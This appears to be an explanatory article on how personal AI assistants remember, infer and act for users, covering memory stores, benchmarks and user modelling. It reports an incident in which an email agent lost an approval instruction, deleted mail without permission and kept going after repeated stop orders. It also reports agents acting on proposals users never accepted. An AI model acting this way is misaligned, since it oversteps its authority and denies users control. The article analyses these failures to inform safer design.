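# Personal AI assistants that remember, predict and infer what their users want

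## The parts of a personal assistant and the terms used for them

A personal AI assistant is a program that carries out tasks for one particular person over months or years. It usually has access to that person's mail, calendar and some accounts, and can use them to answer a message, book a trip or chase an unpaid invoice. A chatbot answers questions but leaves the user to act on the answers. *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy* (Ortutay, 2026) gives the example of a colleague's e-mail. A chatbot helps to word the reply, whereas a newer assistant can in theory receive the message, work out what its user might want to say and send the answer on its own. The assistant needs a memory of its user to do this, along with a way to predict the effects of its actions and an estimate of what the user wants, since nobody spells out every wish in advance.

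The assistant as a whole can be defined by a loop. It observes what has changed, records what may matter later, estimates the situation and the user's goals, predicts the results of its possible actions, acts or asks, and learns from the response. AI Engineer's *Personal Agents*, an overview of the design problems, treats the loop of observation and action as common to all agents. In this account, an agent is personal because it maintains a useful relationship with its user across many separate occasions.

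### An example: the moved flight

In an invented example, a user plans to fly home on Thursday at 18:00. On Tuesday the airline writes that the flight will now leave at 15:00. The user's calendar shows a client meeting on Thursday from 14:30 to 15:30, so the user cannot make both. A 20:00 flight, which lands at 22:00, still has seats. The airline allows one change without a fee and charges for any further change. The assistant can read the user's mail and calendar and can rebook the flight, but only the user can move the meeting.

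The evidence about what the user wants is conflicting. The mail shows that the user and the client needed three weeks to find a date. The assistant's records also contain a note from March, when the user turned down a late flight to be home for the evening. The user has not said which matters more this time.

### What each part contributes

In current products, a language model performs most of the steps in the loop. A language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict the next word or fragment of a word, and it writes by making that prediction repeatedly. An agent is software that chooses actions based on observations. A language model becomes the core of an agent when a surrounding program gives it tools. The model writes a request, such as a calendar search, the program carries it out and returns the result, and the model writes the next step.

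Observation limits what every later part can do. An assistant that can read the mail but not the calendar would report the new departure time but miss the clash.

Recording matters because a language model can read only a limited amount of text at once, its context window, and by itself keeps nothing between sessions. Without stored records, the user would have to explain the wish to be home in the evening again in every session. Developers therefore give the assistant a memory store, a set of records outside the model from which it fetches what it needs. A background process called consolidation merges, rewrites or deletes these records as they pile up. A memory store with errors can be worse than an empty one. AI Engineer reports a case in which a user discussed Thailand and Turkey as alternatives and visited only Thailand, but the stored profile listed both trips as taken.

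The assistant uses its observations and records to estimate the situation and what the person is like. The user model is its description of the user's habits, knowledge, preferences and current circumstances. Goal inference means using what the user does and says to estimate what they are trying to achieve. An assistant that skips goal inference will treat the moved flight as a timetable problem and accept any timetable without an overlap. Stored preferences alone are not enough either, because a person can dislike early meetings and still accept one that a manager asks for. AI Engineer takes this example from PTIME, a calendar assistant of the 2000s. The note from March likewise records only what the user wanted on one evening.

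A world model is a learned model that predicts the next state of an environment from its present state and an action. Without one, an assistant learns an action's consequences only after taking it. Here, the model should predict that a rebooking gets the user home after 22:00 and uses up the free change. A personal world model does the same for one person, and would predict whether this user will accept the later flight or cancel it and look for another.

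The assistant then acts, asks the user, informs the user or stays quiet. It is proactive if it offers or takes an action the user has not asked for, such as offering a new flight before the user has mentioned the problem. It shows deference if it leaves the decision to the user, including a decision to stop the assistant. Never asking risks wasting the free change, but asking every time hands the work back to the user. According to AI Engineer, frequent requests for approval can also teach people to approve by reflex. Being right about what the user wants does not give the assistant permission to act. For example, a record that someone prefers afternoon meetings does not authorise it to send an invitation.

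Learning from the user's response is hard because people may follow advice that does not fit their goal. *The Lumière Project* (Horvitz, Breese and colleagues, 1998) describes a Microsoft experiment from the 1990s in which experts in a separate room watched the screens of people working on spreadsheet tasks and typed advice to them. The users believed the advice came from an experimental help system, and the experts did not know what the tasks were. When the advice was wrong, users often studied it anyway and began to try the features it mentioned. The experts took this as confirmation that they had guessed the goal, and led the users further astray. With practice they became more cautious and phrased their advice conditionally ("if you are trying to do x, then..."). An assistant that treats compliance as agreement can make the same mistake. Silence is even weaker evidence, because a user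 who does not object to a rebooking may not have read the message. An assistant with no learning step will repeat its wrong guess at the next clash.

These parts are functions, and a product does not need a separate module for each. A language model can estimate, predict and choose within a single passage of text. This design is convenient to build, but it makes faults hard to trace. For example, a rebooking that annoys the user may come from an outdated note, or from a poor prediction based on an accurate note.

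### State, reward, belief and hidden information

The terms used in the theory of goal inference come from the mathematics of decisions. A state is a description of everything that matters to a decision at one moment. In the example, it includes the departure times, the seats left on the 20:00 flight, the meeting, the unused free change and what the user wants. An action is anything the assistant can do, including waiting or asking a question. A reward function assigns a number to each combination of state and action, with higher numbers for better results. For a personal assistant, these numbers should reflect the user's own judgement, which the assistant does not know at the start. An assistance game is a model of this situation, in which the person and the assistant share a reward function that only the person knows.

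Since the user's goal is out of sight, the assistant needs a belief: the probabilities it gives to the possible goals or states, which together add up to one. Bayes' rule states how a belief should change when evidence arrives:

P(goal | evidence) = P(evidence | goal) × P(goal) / P(evidence)

Here P(goal) is the probability of the goal before the evidence came in, and P(evidence | goal) is the probability of that evidence if the user has that goal. Dividing by P(evidence), the overall probability of the evidence, makes the new probabilities add up to one.

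A small model from the Lumière work shows the rule in use. Horvitz and colleagues linked two visible clues, a pause after activity and a recent search through several menus, to a hidden fact, namely whether the user would welcome help. The numbers that follow are invented. Suppose that one user in ten wants help at a given moment. Suppose also that users who want help pause in 60 per cent of cases and other users in 20 per cent, since people also stop when the phone rings. After a pause, the probability that the user wants help is

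(0.1 × 0.6) / (0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.2) = 0.25

Now let users who want help search through the menus in 50 per cent of cases and the others in 10 per cent. If the program sees such a search as well, the probability rises to

(0.25 × 0.5) / (0.25 × 0.5 + 0.75 × 0.1) = 0.625

The second step assumes that the two clues are independent once we know whether the user wants help. The result also depends heavily on the starting figure. If only one user in a hundred wanted help, the same two clues would raise the probability to about 13 per cent, and an offer of help would usually be an interruption.

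A partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, is a decision problem that unfolds over time and in which part of the state is hidden. To define one, one lists the states, the actions and the possible observations, and adds three functions. T(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a leads from state s to state s′. R(s, a) is the reward. O(o | s′, a) is the probability of observation o once action a has led to s′. The word "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and the action, so anything from the past that still matters has to be part of the state. After each action and observation the assistant turns its old belief b into a new one, b′:

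b′(s′) ∝ O(o | s′, a) × Σₛ T(s′ | s, a) b(s)

The sum updates the old belief with the predicted effects of the action. The factor in front of it corrects the result using what the assistant then observes, which is Bayes' rule again. The sign ∝ means that the numbers are rescaled to add up to 1. T corresponds to the world model and b to the estimate.

A solution to a POMDP is a rule that picks, for every belief, the action with the highest expected total reward, usually with a small discount on later rewards. Asking the user a question does nothing to the flight and takes a moment of the user's attention, but the answer can improve the assistant's belief. The POMDP puts the value of that improvement on the same scale as the value of rebooking at once, so asking and acting can be compared. Exact solutions are feasible only for small problems, and assistants that run on language models do not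 normally compute them. The POMDP is more useful as a standard for judging their choices.

### Assistants before and after language models

Apple showed what such an assistant might look like long before anyone could build one. Its five-minute film Knowledge Navigator, first shown at an education conference in October 1987, features an agent called Phil. *Apple's Knowledge Navigator concept video (1987)* (Willison, 2024) lists research and calendar management among the tasks Apple imagined for such agents. Phil was not working software. Dubberly (2024), in *Making Knowledge Navigator*, recalls that the film had a budget of $60,000 and took six weeks, and the Apple manager who funded it writes in Dubberly Design Office's *How the Knowledge Navigator Video Came About* that it had nothing to do with the company's product strategy. The working systems of the 1990s each handled a narrow task.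 Calendar Apprentice, described in *Experience With a Learning Personal Assistant* (Mitchell, Caruana and colleagues, 1994), learned from ordinary calendar use to suggest details of new appointments. When a user cut a proposed meeting from 60 minutes to 30, the correction became a training example. Because it learned only from appointments, it could infer little beyond scheduling habits. Lumière, which Microsoft began in 1993, used menu visits, pauses, undone commands and some 600 terms in typed questions to estimate which of about 40 problems an Excel user was facing. It could offer help unasked once the probability that the user needed it passed a threshold that the user could set. But experts had to supply the probabilities, and the researchers needed a special version of Excel to see the user's actions. The Office Assistant, which Microsoft shipped in 1997 on the basis of this research,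 covered up to thousands of goals in each program, but it kept no lasting profile of the user, considered only the most recent actions and presented its inferences only on request.

CALO, the Cognitive Assistant that Learns and Organizes, was designed to help with office work in general. DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, funded it from 2003 under a programme that sought computers able to learn from experience, explain what they are doing and cope with surprise, according to DARPA's *Personalized Assistant that Learns (PAL)*. The programme lasted five years, cost $150 million and involved more than 300 researchers, according to *Artificial intelligence*, a short history by SRI, the institute that led the project. MIT Technology Review's *Software That Learns from Users* (2007) reports that CALO could infer from e-mail patterns which people and projects mattered to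 its user, extract to-do items from meeting transcripts and decide to reschedule a meeting when a key participant dropped out. But it contained many separate learning systems, and the researchers had to build another engine to make their uncertain outputs consistent. SRI drew on the work for Siri, which became a separate company in 2007. Stanford HAI's *The Future of Personal AI* (2026) finds a similar limit in three decades of personalised software. Each domain had its own engine for its own data, so a film recommender could not use a calendar. A language model can read calendars, e-mails and medical notes, sometimes less precisely than a purpose-built system but with far less work to set up. This removed one obstacle but did not guarantee a good product. On 1 September 2026, Siegler's *Can Someone Finally Architect Personal Assistant AI?* still described the personal assistant as something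 the industry always promises and never delivers, though it allowed that the technology might be ready this time. Between 8 September and 21 October 2026, Meta launched Muse, OpenAI launched dots and Anthropic introduced Claude Duet as a research preview. All three are proactive assistants, according to Shao's *Anthropic joins Meta and OpenAI's personal AI assistant race with Duet* (2026).

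## How the assistant stores, updates and retrieves what it has learned

An assistant that serves one user for years reads far more than it will need again. Its developers must decide what it writes to the memory store, in what form, when it revises or deletes a record, and how it finds the right record later. Mistakes at any of these steps can go unnoticed for months, because the user sees only the resulting answer or action.

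### Deciding what to write

The simplest policy is to save what the user asks the assistant to save. ChatGPT started with this approach in its "saved memories" feature of April 2024. According to *Dreaming*, OpenAI's announcement of a newer memory system, the feature wrote records only during a conversation and relied on strong cues, such as a request to remember a trip to Singapore in July. Details the user mentioned only in passing were not carried over to the next session.

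In newer systems, a language model picks out facts that seem worth keeping from conversations, mail or even activity on the user's screen. For each fact, it looks up similar records, then adds the fact, updates an existing record, deletes one or changes nothing. *Memory-R1* (Yan, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gives a simplified example, from a test conversation, of how this can go wrong. A user mentions adopting a dog named Buddy and later mentions adopting another named Scout. An untrained memory manager treats the second statement as contradicting the first, so it deletes the record of Buddy and adds one for Scout. It should have updated the existing record to include both dogs.

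The system also needs a rule for how much text to treat as one unit. Units with a fixed number of messages can separate an event from its outcome or combine it with an unrelated one. *QUMem* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a small classifier that compares each user message with the one before it and closes the current episode when the subject changes. In the flight example, the messages about the airline's notice, the other flights and the final decision would form one episode. Because the classifier compares only neighbouring messages, however, a question about dinner in the middle would split the episode in two.

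Many systems file a record under the date of the conversation, even when the user is talking about a past or future event. *Beyond Dialogue Time* (Su, Guo and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who talks on 28 May about a trip on 29 May. The system it describes stores the time of the event and the period during which each fact holds. When a new fact contradicts an old one, the system can mark the old one as no longer valid and keep it as history.

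### Kinds of record

The raw log keeps messages and actions word for word. It is long and inefficient to search, but it is the only record that no model has interpreted. In the flight example, it contains the airline's notice and the emails in which the user and the client tried to find a date. From the log, the assistant can derive facts (the ticket allows one free change), preferences (the user likes to be home in the evening), goals (the user wants to keep this client) and procedures (the steps that worked the last time it changed a booking with this airline). *A Survey of Agent Memory in the Second Half* (Huang, Zhang et al., 2026) uses terms from psychology for similar distinctions. Episodic memory covers particular events, semantic memory covers general facts, and procedural memory covers skills and routines. Working memory is whatever the agent keeps available for the current task,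 which for a language model is mostly the contents of the context window.

These kinds of record go out of date at different rates, so storing them as one is a mistake. Wang and colleagues describe a programmer who mentions in a single conversation that they like concise code and that their current project must run on Python 3.9. The preference may last for years, while the Python requirement ends with the project. Their system writes two records, each linked to the messages that support it. It also stores what they call transferable insights. For example, if a user has joined a swimming club and prefers classes with a supportive atmosphere, the system may infer that this person tends to choose low-pressure places to exercise. That insight can help with a later question about yoga classes, but it is more likely to be wrong than the other records because the user never said it.

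Developers could instead train the model itself on what it learns about the user. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) explains that once an experience is spread across a model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, it becomes much harder to find a single fact, trace its source or delete it. Records outside the model can be revised one at a time, which is important when they concern a person.

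### Consolidation and OpenAI's dreaming

As records pile up, they overlap and contradict each other. Consolidation is meant to fix this, but it takes a lot of computation because a language model has to reread and rewrite much of the store. Su and colleagues therefore update individual facts as messages arrive and rebuild the summaries only about once a month, or after a set number of new messages.

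OpenAI calls its version of consolidation "dreaming". The first version, introduced in April 2025, automatically went through a user's chat history in the background and picked out useful context. It made up for some of the weaknesses of saved memories, which tended to go stale, but OpenAI concedes that it was never good enough to work alone. The June 2026 version replaces the combination of the two with a single system built on the background process. According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT now saves narrative dossiers about you*, it writes a prose profile with sections such as work, hobbies and travel, where the older feature kept a list of separate facts. It also updates the profile over time, so that a planned trip to Singapore becomes a past one when the trip ends. Without this step, a user who is back home and looking for a takeaway that is still open may be shown restaurants in Singapore.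 The new version went first to paying users in the United States. OpenAI planned to include free users within weeks, having cut the computing power needed to serve them by a factor of about five.

OpenAI tests whether ChatGPT recalls facts the user has mentioned, follows the user's preferences and gives answers that fit the current date. The Decoder reports that factual recall rose from 41.5 per cent with saved memories in 2024 to 67.9 per cent in 2025 and 82.8 per cent with the new version. Preference following rose from 31.4 to 71.3 per cent, and the score for staying current rose from 52.2 per cent in 2025 to 75.1 per cent. The new version still failed about one factual question in six and one time-dependent question in four. OpenAI built these tests around the abilities it was trying to improve, so they are better evidence of progress between versions than of error rates in daily use.

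ChatGPT shows users only a summary of its memory state. On the summary page, they can correct an entry, add one or tell ChatGPT not to mention a subject again. Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT's new memory builds a profile of you on its own* reports that OpenAI acknowledges the summary may not capture everything ChatGPT remembers. Omissions matter most for inferences, because a wrong assumption that never appears on the page can go on shaping answers without the user knowing to correct it.

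Some agents instead keep notes and standing instructions in ordinary text files, which users can read and edit. One example is OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people can run on their own computers. Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta, deleted every instruction to "be proactive" that she could find in its files, according to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*. She later wrote that she might have missed something. The files contain everything the agent has stored, but users have to read them all and predict how the model will apply each line.

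### Training a memory manager

A model can learn to choose the right operation in cases like that of the two dogs. Yan and colleagues train a memory manager to do this by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries out actions and becomes more likely to repeat those that earn a reward. The manager chooses an operation, and a second model answers a question from the changed store. The manager earns a reward of 1 if the answer exactly matches the reference answer and 0 otherwise, so nobody has to label individual operations as right or wrong.

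In one variant, the manager tries several operations in the same situation and training compares their rewards:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / std(r)

Here rᵢ is the reward for operation i, and std(r) is the standard deviation of the rewards in the group. Suppose the manager tries four operations and only the update leads to a correct answer. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. The update gets an advantage, Aᵢ, of about 1.7 and the others get about −0.6 each, so the manager will choose the update more often. In another stage, the answering model learns to pick out the useful records from the 60 that a search returns.

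After training on only 152 questions, the system scored 62.7 out of 100 on LoCoMo, a test of memory for long conversations, with another language model judging the answers. Mem0, a commercial memory system that uses an untrained model for the same four operations, scored 45.7 with the same underlying model. Most of the gain came from training the model for the job, whether by reinforcement learning or by imitation. A version that learned by imitating GPT-5 scored 58.8, and with a different underlying model the two training methods scored almost the same, at 61.5 and 61.1. The reward also depends entirely on the training questions, so the system is rewarded for keeping a record that will matter in half a year only if one of those questions needs something similar.

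### Ranking records for retrieval

When a request arrives, the assistant has to choose which records to copy into the context window. A common approach is to give each record a score and take the highest. One such score combines three quantities:

score = w₁ × relevance + w₂ × recency + w₃ × importance

Relevance measures how close the record is in meaning to the request, usually by turning both texts into lists of numbers and comparing them. Recency falls with age, for instance by half every h days, which gives 0.5^(age/h). Importance can be a rating from 0 to 1 that a language model assigns when it writes the record. The weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ set how much each quantity counts.

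In the flight example, the user asks the assistant to deal with the moved flight. All weights are 1, and recency halves every 60 days. The numbers are invented.

| Record | Age in days | Relevance | Recency | Importance | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The airline allows one free change | 0 | 0.8 | 1.00 | 0.5 | 2.30 |
| User and client needed three weeks to find a date | 10 | 0.3 | 0.89 | 0.9 | 2.09 |
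| User turned down a late flight to be home for the evening | 180 | 0.9 | 0.13 | 0.6 | 1.63 |

If the assistant fetches only two records, it misses the note from March and may book the 20:00 flight without detecting a problem. If recency halves once a year instead, the note rises to 2.21 while the record about the client stays at 2.18, so the assistant misses how hard the meeting was to arrange. Ranking by relevance alone has the same effect, because the mails with the client never mention a flight. Fetching three records would solve this small case, but a real store holds thousands, and the score would still rate each record separately when the decision depends on a conflict between two of them.

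Wang and colleagues address this by planning retrieval around the request, using three language-model agents in sequence. The first lists what the assistant needs to find out from the user's history. For the moved flight, this might include whether the user still avoids late flights, why they avoided them, and how easily the meeting could move. The second turns each need into one or more searches and chooses which kinds of record to search. The third reads the results together and describes the user's current situation, including which preferences have changed and which apply here.

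On PersonaMem, a test in which the assistant picks the best of four responses after a long history, this system answered 61.0 per cent of questions correctly with GPT-4o-mini as the underlying model. Mem0, the next best, scored 53.0 per cent. Removing the planning stage lowered the system's accuracy to 54.5 per cent, a larger drop than removing any other part caused. Accuracy was slightly lower with ten records per search than with five. On KnowU-Bench, where an agent must turn a user's history into actions on a phone, the system's success rate was only 17.4 per cent, compared with 12.8 per cent for Mem0.

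Favouring recent records can also push the right ones down, such as when a user asks what they decided in the spring about late flights. Su and colleagues' method first identifies the period the request refers to. It then ranks records from that period above all others and uses similarity only to order records within each group.

### Retrieval or the whole history

As context windows have grown, developers have gained the simpler option of skipping retrieval and giving the model everything. *PersonaMem-v3* (Jiang, Yuan et al., 2026) compares this approach with retrieval. Its test uses 200 synthetic users, built by pooling and resampling real people's social-media activity, with more than a million recorded events in total, such as likes, saves and skipped posts. GPT-5.5 used these events to generate messages, chatbot conversations and a calendar for each user. A typical history is about 400,000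 tokens, the words and word fragments that a language model processes. The tasks range from recommending a restaurant after a move to noticing that the user is about to make a mistake.

GPT-5.5 scored 53.4 per cent when given the whole history, 49.4 per cent with a text memory that it rewrote as the history went on, and 48.8 per cent with Mem0. But the whole history used about 417,000 tokens per request, compared with about 5,300 for the text memory and 3,600 for Mem0. Gemini 3.5 Flash scored higher with the text memory (51.5 per cent) than with the whole history (47.7 per cent).

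Scores differed widely between tasks. GPT-5.5 tracked changed preferences better with the text memory (79.7 per cent) than with the whole history (73.1 per cent). But when users asked for an old post they only vaguely remembered, its score fell from 48.8 per cent with the whole history to 6.2 per cent with the text memory. A summary written months earlier is unlikely to contain the detail a user wants today. Agents that searched the raw files with ordinary file tools did as well overall as models given the whole history. GPT-5.5 scored 53.2 per cent this way, using about 132,000 tokens. These agents also found the vaguely remembered posts more often (55.6 per cent). It therefore seems sensible to pair a short profile with a searchable raw log.

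Other results also count against reading the whole history. On LongMemEval, a set of 500 questions about past conversations, Su and colleagues measured 56.8 per cent accuracy from reading the whole history, 61.0 per cent from plain retrieval by similarity and 74.8 per cent from their own system. The gap was widest on questions about time, where the accuracies were 31.6, 39.9 and 69.9 per cent. On the 30 questions about preferences, though, their system did worse than plain retrieval (40.0 against 53.3 per cent), so one method may not suit every kind of record.

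### Stale facts and deleted facts that return

An assistant should forget what has expired, what the user has corrected and what the user has asked it to remove. It can also forget by accident, when a record still exists but its rank has fallen so low that no search returns it. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* calls this "functional forgetting".

Most memory tests reward an answer for containing the right fact and ignore any outdated ones next to it. Uddin, Shubham and colleagues (2026), in *From Recall to Forgetting*, designed a test called Memora to close this gap. It simulates the conversations of ten people over a week, a month and a quarter. In the quarterly version, each person has almost 2,000 sessions, with about 1,170 changes to what the assistant should remember. Of these changes, 18 per cent are updates and 19 per cent are deletions. The questions ask the assistant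 to recall something, to reason over several records or to recommend something. Each comes with a list of facts that the answer must include and, where relevant, a list of outdated or deleted facts that it must not use. The score is

FAMA = max(0, MPA − λ × (1 − FAA))

MPA is the share of required facts that the answer includes, and FAA is the share of forbidden facts that it avoids. The weight λ is the number of forbidden facts divided by the total number of required and forbidden facts. If an answer contains all three required facts but also the only forbidden one, λ is 0.25 and the score is 0.75, whereas the same answer would get full marks on an ordinary recall test.

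Uddin and colleagues tested six memory systems, along with four language models that had no memory store and read as much of the history as would fit. A-Mem, the memory system with the best recall, scored 71.8 out of 100 on recall in the weekly version and 40.8 in the quarterly one. MemoBase fell from 43.6 to 15.2. The four language models scored between 17 and 23 on quarterly recall, but they did better than most memory systems at quarterly recommendations. No system scored above 11 on quarterly reasoning questions, such as how much of a monthly budget was left after several expenses.

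The longer the memory systems ran, the more they relied on outdated facts. Their penalty for this grew from 18.2 points in the weekly version to 29.5 in the quarterly one, out of a possible 300 for the three tasks together. In a sample of 25 wrong recommendations, 16 came from an old preference that the system had failed to discard. One user, for example, had moved from non-fiction to contemporary fiction but was still recommended a historical biography. The conversations are simulated, and all six memory systems used GPT-4o-mini to write their answers. Newer models may well do better, but they would still have to read the same memory stores, which are partly at fault.

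Memora scores outdated and deleted facts together, so it gives no separate rate for deleted facts that come back. A deleted fact can come back because the same fact may exist in the raw log, in a record of its own and in a summary. If the user deletes only the record, the next round of consolidation can derive the fact again from the log. To make a deletion last, the assistant has to remove every copy or leave a marker that stops it from writing the fact again. Jiang and colleagues test a similar problem with requests where personal context would be out of place, in some cases because the user has explicitly ruled out a subject. Scores ranged from 59.7 to 83.4 per cent, and GPT-5.5 did somewhat worse with either memory system than with the whole history.

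### One event taken for a habit

If the assistant consolidates the note from March into "prefers early flights", it records a single refusal as a habit, and the summary no longer shows how little evidence there was.

When they built their synthetic users, Jiang and colleagues had to decide how much evidence was enough to establish a preference. An explicit action such as a like counts as one point in favour of a preference, and an implicit one such as watching a video to the end counts as half a point. A lasting preference needs 20 points if the evidence is explicit and 50 if it is implicit. A short-term interest, such as one tied to a trip, needs only three. They chose these values by trial for one set of social-media data, where users average more than 4,000 events a month. The values would not carry over to flights, because few people book 20 in a year. An assistant will often have to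 act on little evidence, but it can at least store the count and the date along with the conclusion.

No study seems to have directly measured how often assistants mistake one event for a habit. The closest measure is a PersonaMem-v3 task that tests whether a system uses a short-term interest while it lasts and drops it afterwards. The eight combinations of model and memory scored between 44.9 and 60.3 per cent. Both models tested with the text memory scored lower with it than with the whole history, which fits the suspicion that summaries make it harder to tell a passing phase from a lasting trait.

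An assistant can also use an accurate record when it isn't relevant. Jiang and colleagues call this over-personalisation and count sycophancy among its forms. On general questions that needed no personalisation, GPT-5.5 scored 85.2 per cent with the whole history, 77.9 per cent with the text memory and 74.9 per cent with Mem0. This may be because a short profile puts a few preferences in front of the model at every request. But Gemini 3.5 Flash improved slightly with the text memory, so the effect depends on the model.

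### Proposals remembered as agreements

The assistant's own suggestions also end up in memory. Suppose it had asked in March whether to turn down all late flights from then on, and the user had moved on without replying. A record that reads "turn down late flights" would look exactly like an instruction from the user.

Chen, Chen and colleagues studied this problem in *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* (October 2026). They wrote 160 scenarios in which an assistant proposes a standing arrangement, such as declining sales pitches without asking. Each scenario has five versions. In four of them, the user accepts the proposal, ignores it, revises it or accepts it only for certain situations. In the fifth, the assistant never makes the proposal. The proposal appears in a history of 18 sessions over several months, followed by a case to which it might apply. The assistant should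 act if the user accepted and ask if the user did not reply.

The main measure, sensitivity, is the share of matched pairs in which the assistant gets both cases right. An assistant that always acts or always asks scores zero. Four models were each tested with four memory systems, with the full history, and with no history, and the highest sensitivity was 0.23. Good memory in the usual sense did not help much. MemOS, one of the memory systems, scored 0.75 on a standard test of updated facts, but its sensitivity with the same model was only 0.11. Models given the full history scored between 0.03 and 0.14. All four models were small, fast versions, so the best current models might score higher.

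More memory sometimes made the problem worse. When the researchers gave one model the text of earlier proposals on top of its Mem0 records, the share of ignored proposals that it carried out rose from 26 to 53 per cent. They also tested two complete personal agents, Hermes and OpenJarvis, which recorded between 86 and 100 per cent of the ignored proposals they kept as confirmed information or facts about the user. Once a proposal was recorded this way, neither the agent nor a person reading the store could tell that the user had never agreed to it. An attacker who plants a false record would benefit from the same confusion about who said what.

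The errors arose at different stages. LangMem lost the relevant information while writing to memory in 46 per cent of its errors, and A-Mem failed to retrieve it in 55 per cent of its errors. When the model was given the full history, 71 per cent of errors occurred even though the history contained the evidence. Recording whether the user had accepted each proposal helped considerably. With step-by-step reasoning on, one model's sensitivity rose from 0.07 with only the text of the proposals to 0.73 when each proposal carried its status.

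Chen and colleagues turned this into an add-on called the Grounding Layer. It keeps a ledger of who proposed what, whether the user accepted and where the arrangement applies. Before any consequential action, the program checks the ledger and, if needed, the original conversation. With LangMem as the memory system, one model's sensitivity rose from 0.21 to 0.51 and its rate of unauthorised actions fell from 0.44 to 0.08. For another model, sensitivity rose from 0.17 to 0.36 and the rate fell from 0.30 to 0.09. These are large improvements, but sensitivity is still far from perfect. Real conversations are also less clear-cut than the scenarios. In a collection of ChatGPT conversations, users accepted 41.3 per cent of the assistant's proposals only implicitly and did not take up 24.3 per cent at all, and the agents in the study treated these two responses much alike.

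### Instructions lost in compression

An assistant can also lose an instruction within a single task. When its context window fills up, the assistant may replace older text with a summary, a step developers call compaction. If the summary omits an instruction from the start of the session, the assistant continues without it.

This happened to Summer Yue in February 2026, according to her posts, which Willison (2026) reproduces. Yue had asked an OpenClaw agent to go through her inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, and had added "don't action until I tell you to". This had worked well on a small test inbox, but her real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, and by her account the agent lost the instruction in the process. It started deleting mail in bulk. A screenshot shows Yue ordering it to stop three times between 18:01 and 18:03 while it kept running commands. One command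 was meant to trash everything older than 15 February that was not on a list of messages to keep. She could not stop the agent from her phone and had to run to the computer that hosted it.

It is unclear how much mail the agent deleted. Krebs on Security (2026) describes mass deletion, whereas AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) lists the case as an attempt. Fortune (2026) quotes a speaker at an industry congress who said the agent had deleted the entire inbox, which goes further than Yue's posts. All these accounts, and the diagnosis of compaction, rest on what Yue published. Compaction plausibly explains why the agent started without approval, but not why it carried on after three new orders to stop.

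Developers can reduce this risk by storing standing instructions separately from the text that the agent compresses and reinserting them word for word after each compaction. A check outside the model is safer still. If the delete command requires the user's confirmation, as in the Grounding Layer's check before consequential actions, it will still require it after the instruction has dropped out of the context window.

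## Building a description of the user from what the user does

Most of the information an assistant would need about its user never comes up in conversation. In the flight example, the user might open the booking page for the 20:00 flight, look at it for a minute and close it. A series of screenshots would record this, but the chat history would not. Lumière used clues of this kind, but only inside Excel. Models that read images as well as text can now describe almost any screen in words, so an assistant can build its description of the user from activity in every program on a computer. That description is a collection of guesses, so the assistant also needs an estimate of how reliable each one is.

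### From a screenshot to a statement about a person

*Creating General User Models from Computer Use* (Shaikh, Horvitz and colleagues, 2025) introduces the General User Model, or GUM, a collection of plain-language statements about one person, called propositions. Each proposition has a confidence between 0 and 1, a decay rate, a written justification and links to the observations behind it.

An observation is a factual record with a source and a time. When the user types or clicks, a program takes a screenshot, and a model turns it into a transcript of the screen and a short description of what the user did. Notifications, files and e-mails can enter the system in the same way.

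The Audit module then checks whether the user would expect the system to keep this information. It applies contextual integrity, the principle that information should flow only in ways that fit the setting where it was shared. For example, the module should let through a work e-mail about a conference but block a banking password.

Next, the Propose module writes down what the observation suggests about the user, states a proposition and rates the evidence for it from 1 to 10. The system converts this rating to a confidence score. The module's instructions are to be cautious, since a window can be open without the user paying attention to it.

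The Retrieve module looks for existing propositions on the same subject. It searches by shared words, avoids near-duplicates and lowers the relevance r of older propositions:

adjusted relevance = r × exp(−2αt)

Here t is the proposition's age in days and α is the decay rate. With α = 0.1, a proposition keeps about 82 per cent of its relevance after a day and 25 per cent after a week. With α = 0.6, it keeps 30 per cent after a day and almost nothing after a week. The paper is inconsistent about whether a higher α means faster or slower decay. It gives "is a Ph.D. student" a value of 1.0 as an example of slow decay, but under the formula that statement would fade fastest.

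A language model labels each search result as identical, similar or unrelated to the new proposition. The Revise module takes the similar ones, together with their evidence, and rewrites the text, the confidence and the decay rate. Contradictory evidence can lower the confidence to zero. The proposition then stays in the store, but searches skip it by default. In one example, the system records with a confidence of 0.6 that the user looks at ice cream recipes while writing. It then observes the user sending such recipes to a colleague during a meeting, and concludes that ice cream recipes regularly distract the user, with a confidence of 1.0, which is high for so little evidence.

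### The wedding invitation and the suit

Suppose a friend's wedding invitation appears on the user's screen. The observation is a transcript of the invitation, and if the Audit module does not block it, Propose derives several statements from it. "User is invited to friend's wedding" gets a confidence of 1.0 because the invitation is direct evidence of it. "User needs to buy or rent a suit for the wedding" gets only 0.4 because the invitation does not show whether the user already owns a suit.

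A search of the GUM returns related propositions. The user seems to own no suitable formal wear (confidence 0.6), which the system inferred from visits to clothing sites, and has to budget as a doctoral student (0.5). Gumbo, an assistant that Shaikh and colleagues built on the GUM, combined propositions like these and found the paper's first author a place to rent a suit within budget. The evidence that the user lacked formal wear is weak, because people look at clothes for many reasons. A receipt for a suit should later lower the confidence, but only if the system can read it.

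### How good the confidences are

A user model is calibrated if its confidences match how often it is right. Of all the statements to which it assigns a confidence of 0.7, about 70 per cent should be true. This matters because an assistant can reasonably search for suits on a weak guess that the user needs one, but should not buy a suit on that basis.

To test the GUM, 18 people each had it process their last 200 e-mails and then judged ten of the statements it produced. They rated 76.15 per cent of the statements as accurate, with a margin of error of about six points, and 100 per cent of those with the highest confidence. The perfect score probably covers few statements. If the 180 statements were spread evenly over the ten confidence levels, about 18 were at the top, and even with all 18 correct, the true error rate could be as high as 15 per cent.

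The Brier score measures the average squared gap between confidence and outcome:

Brier = (1/n) × Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

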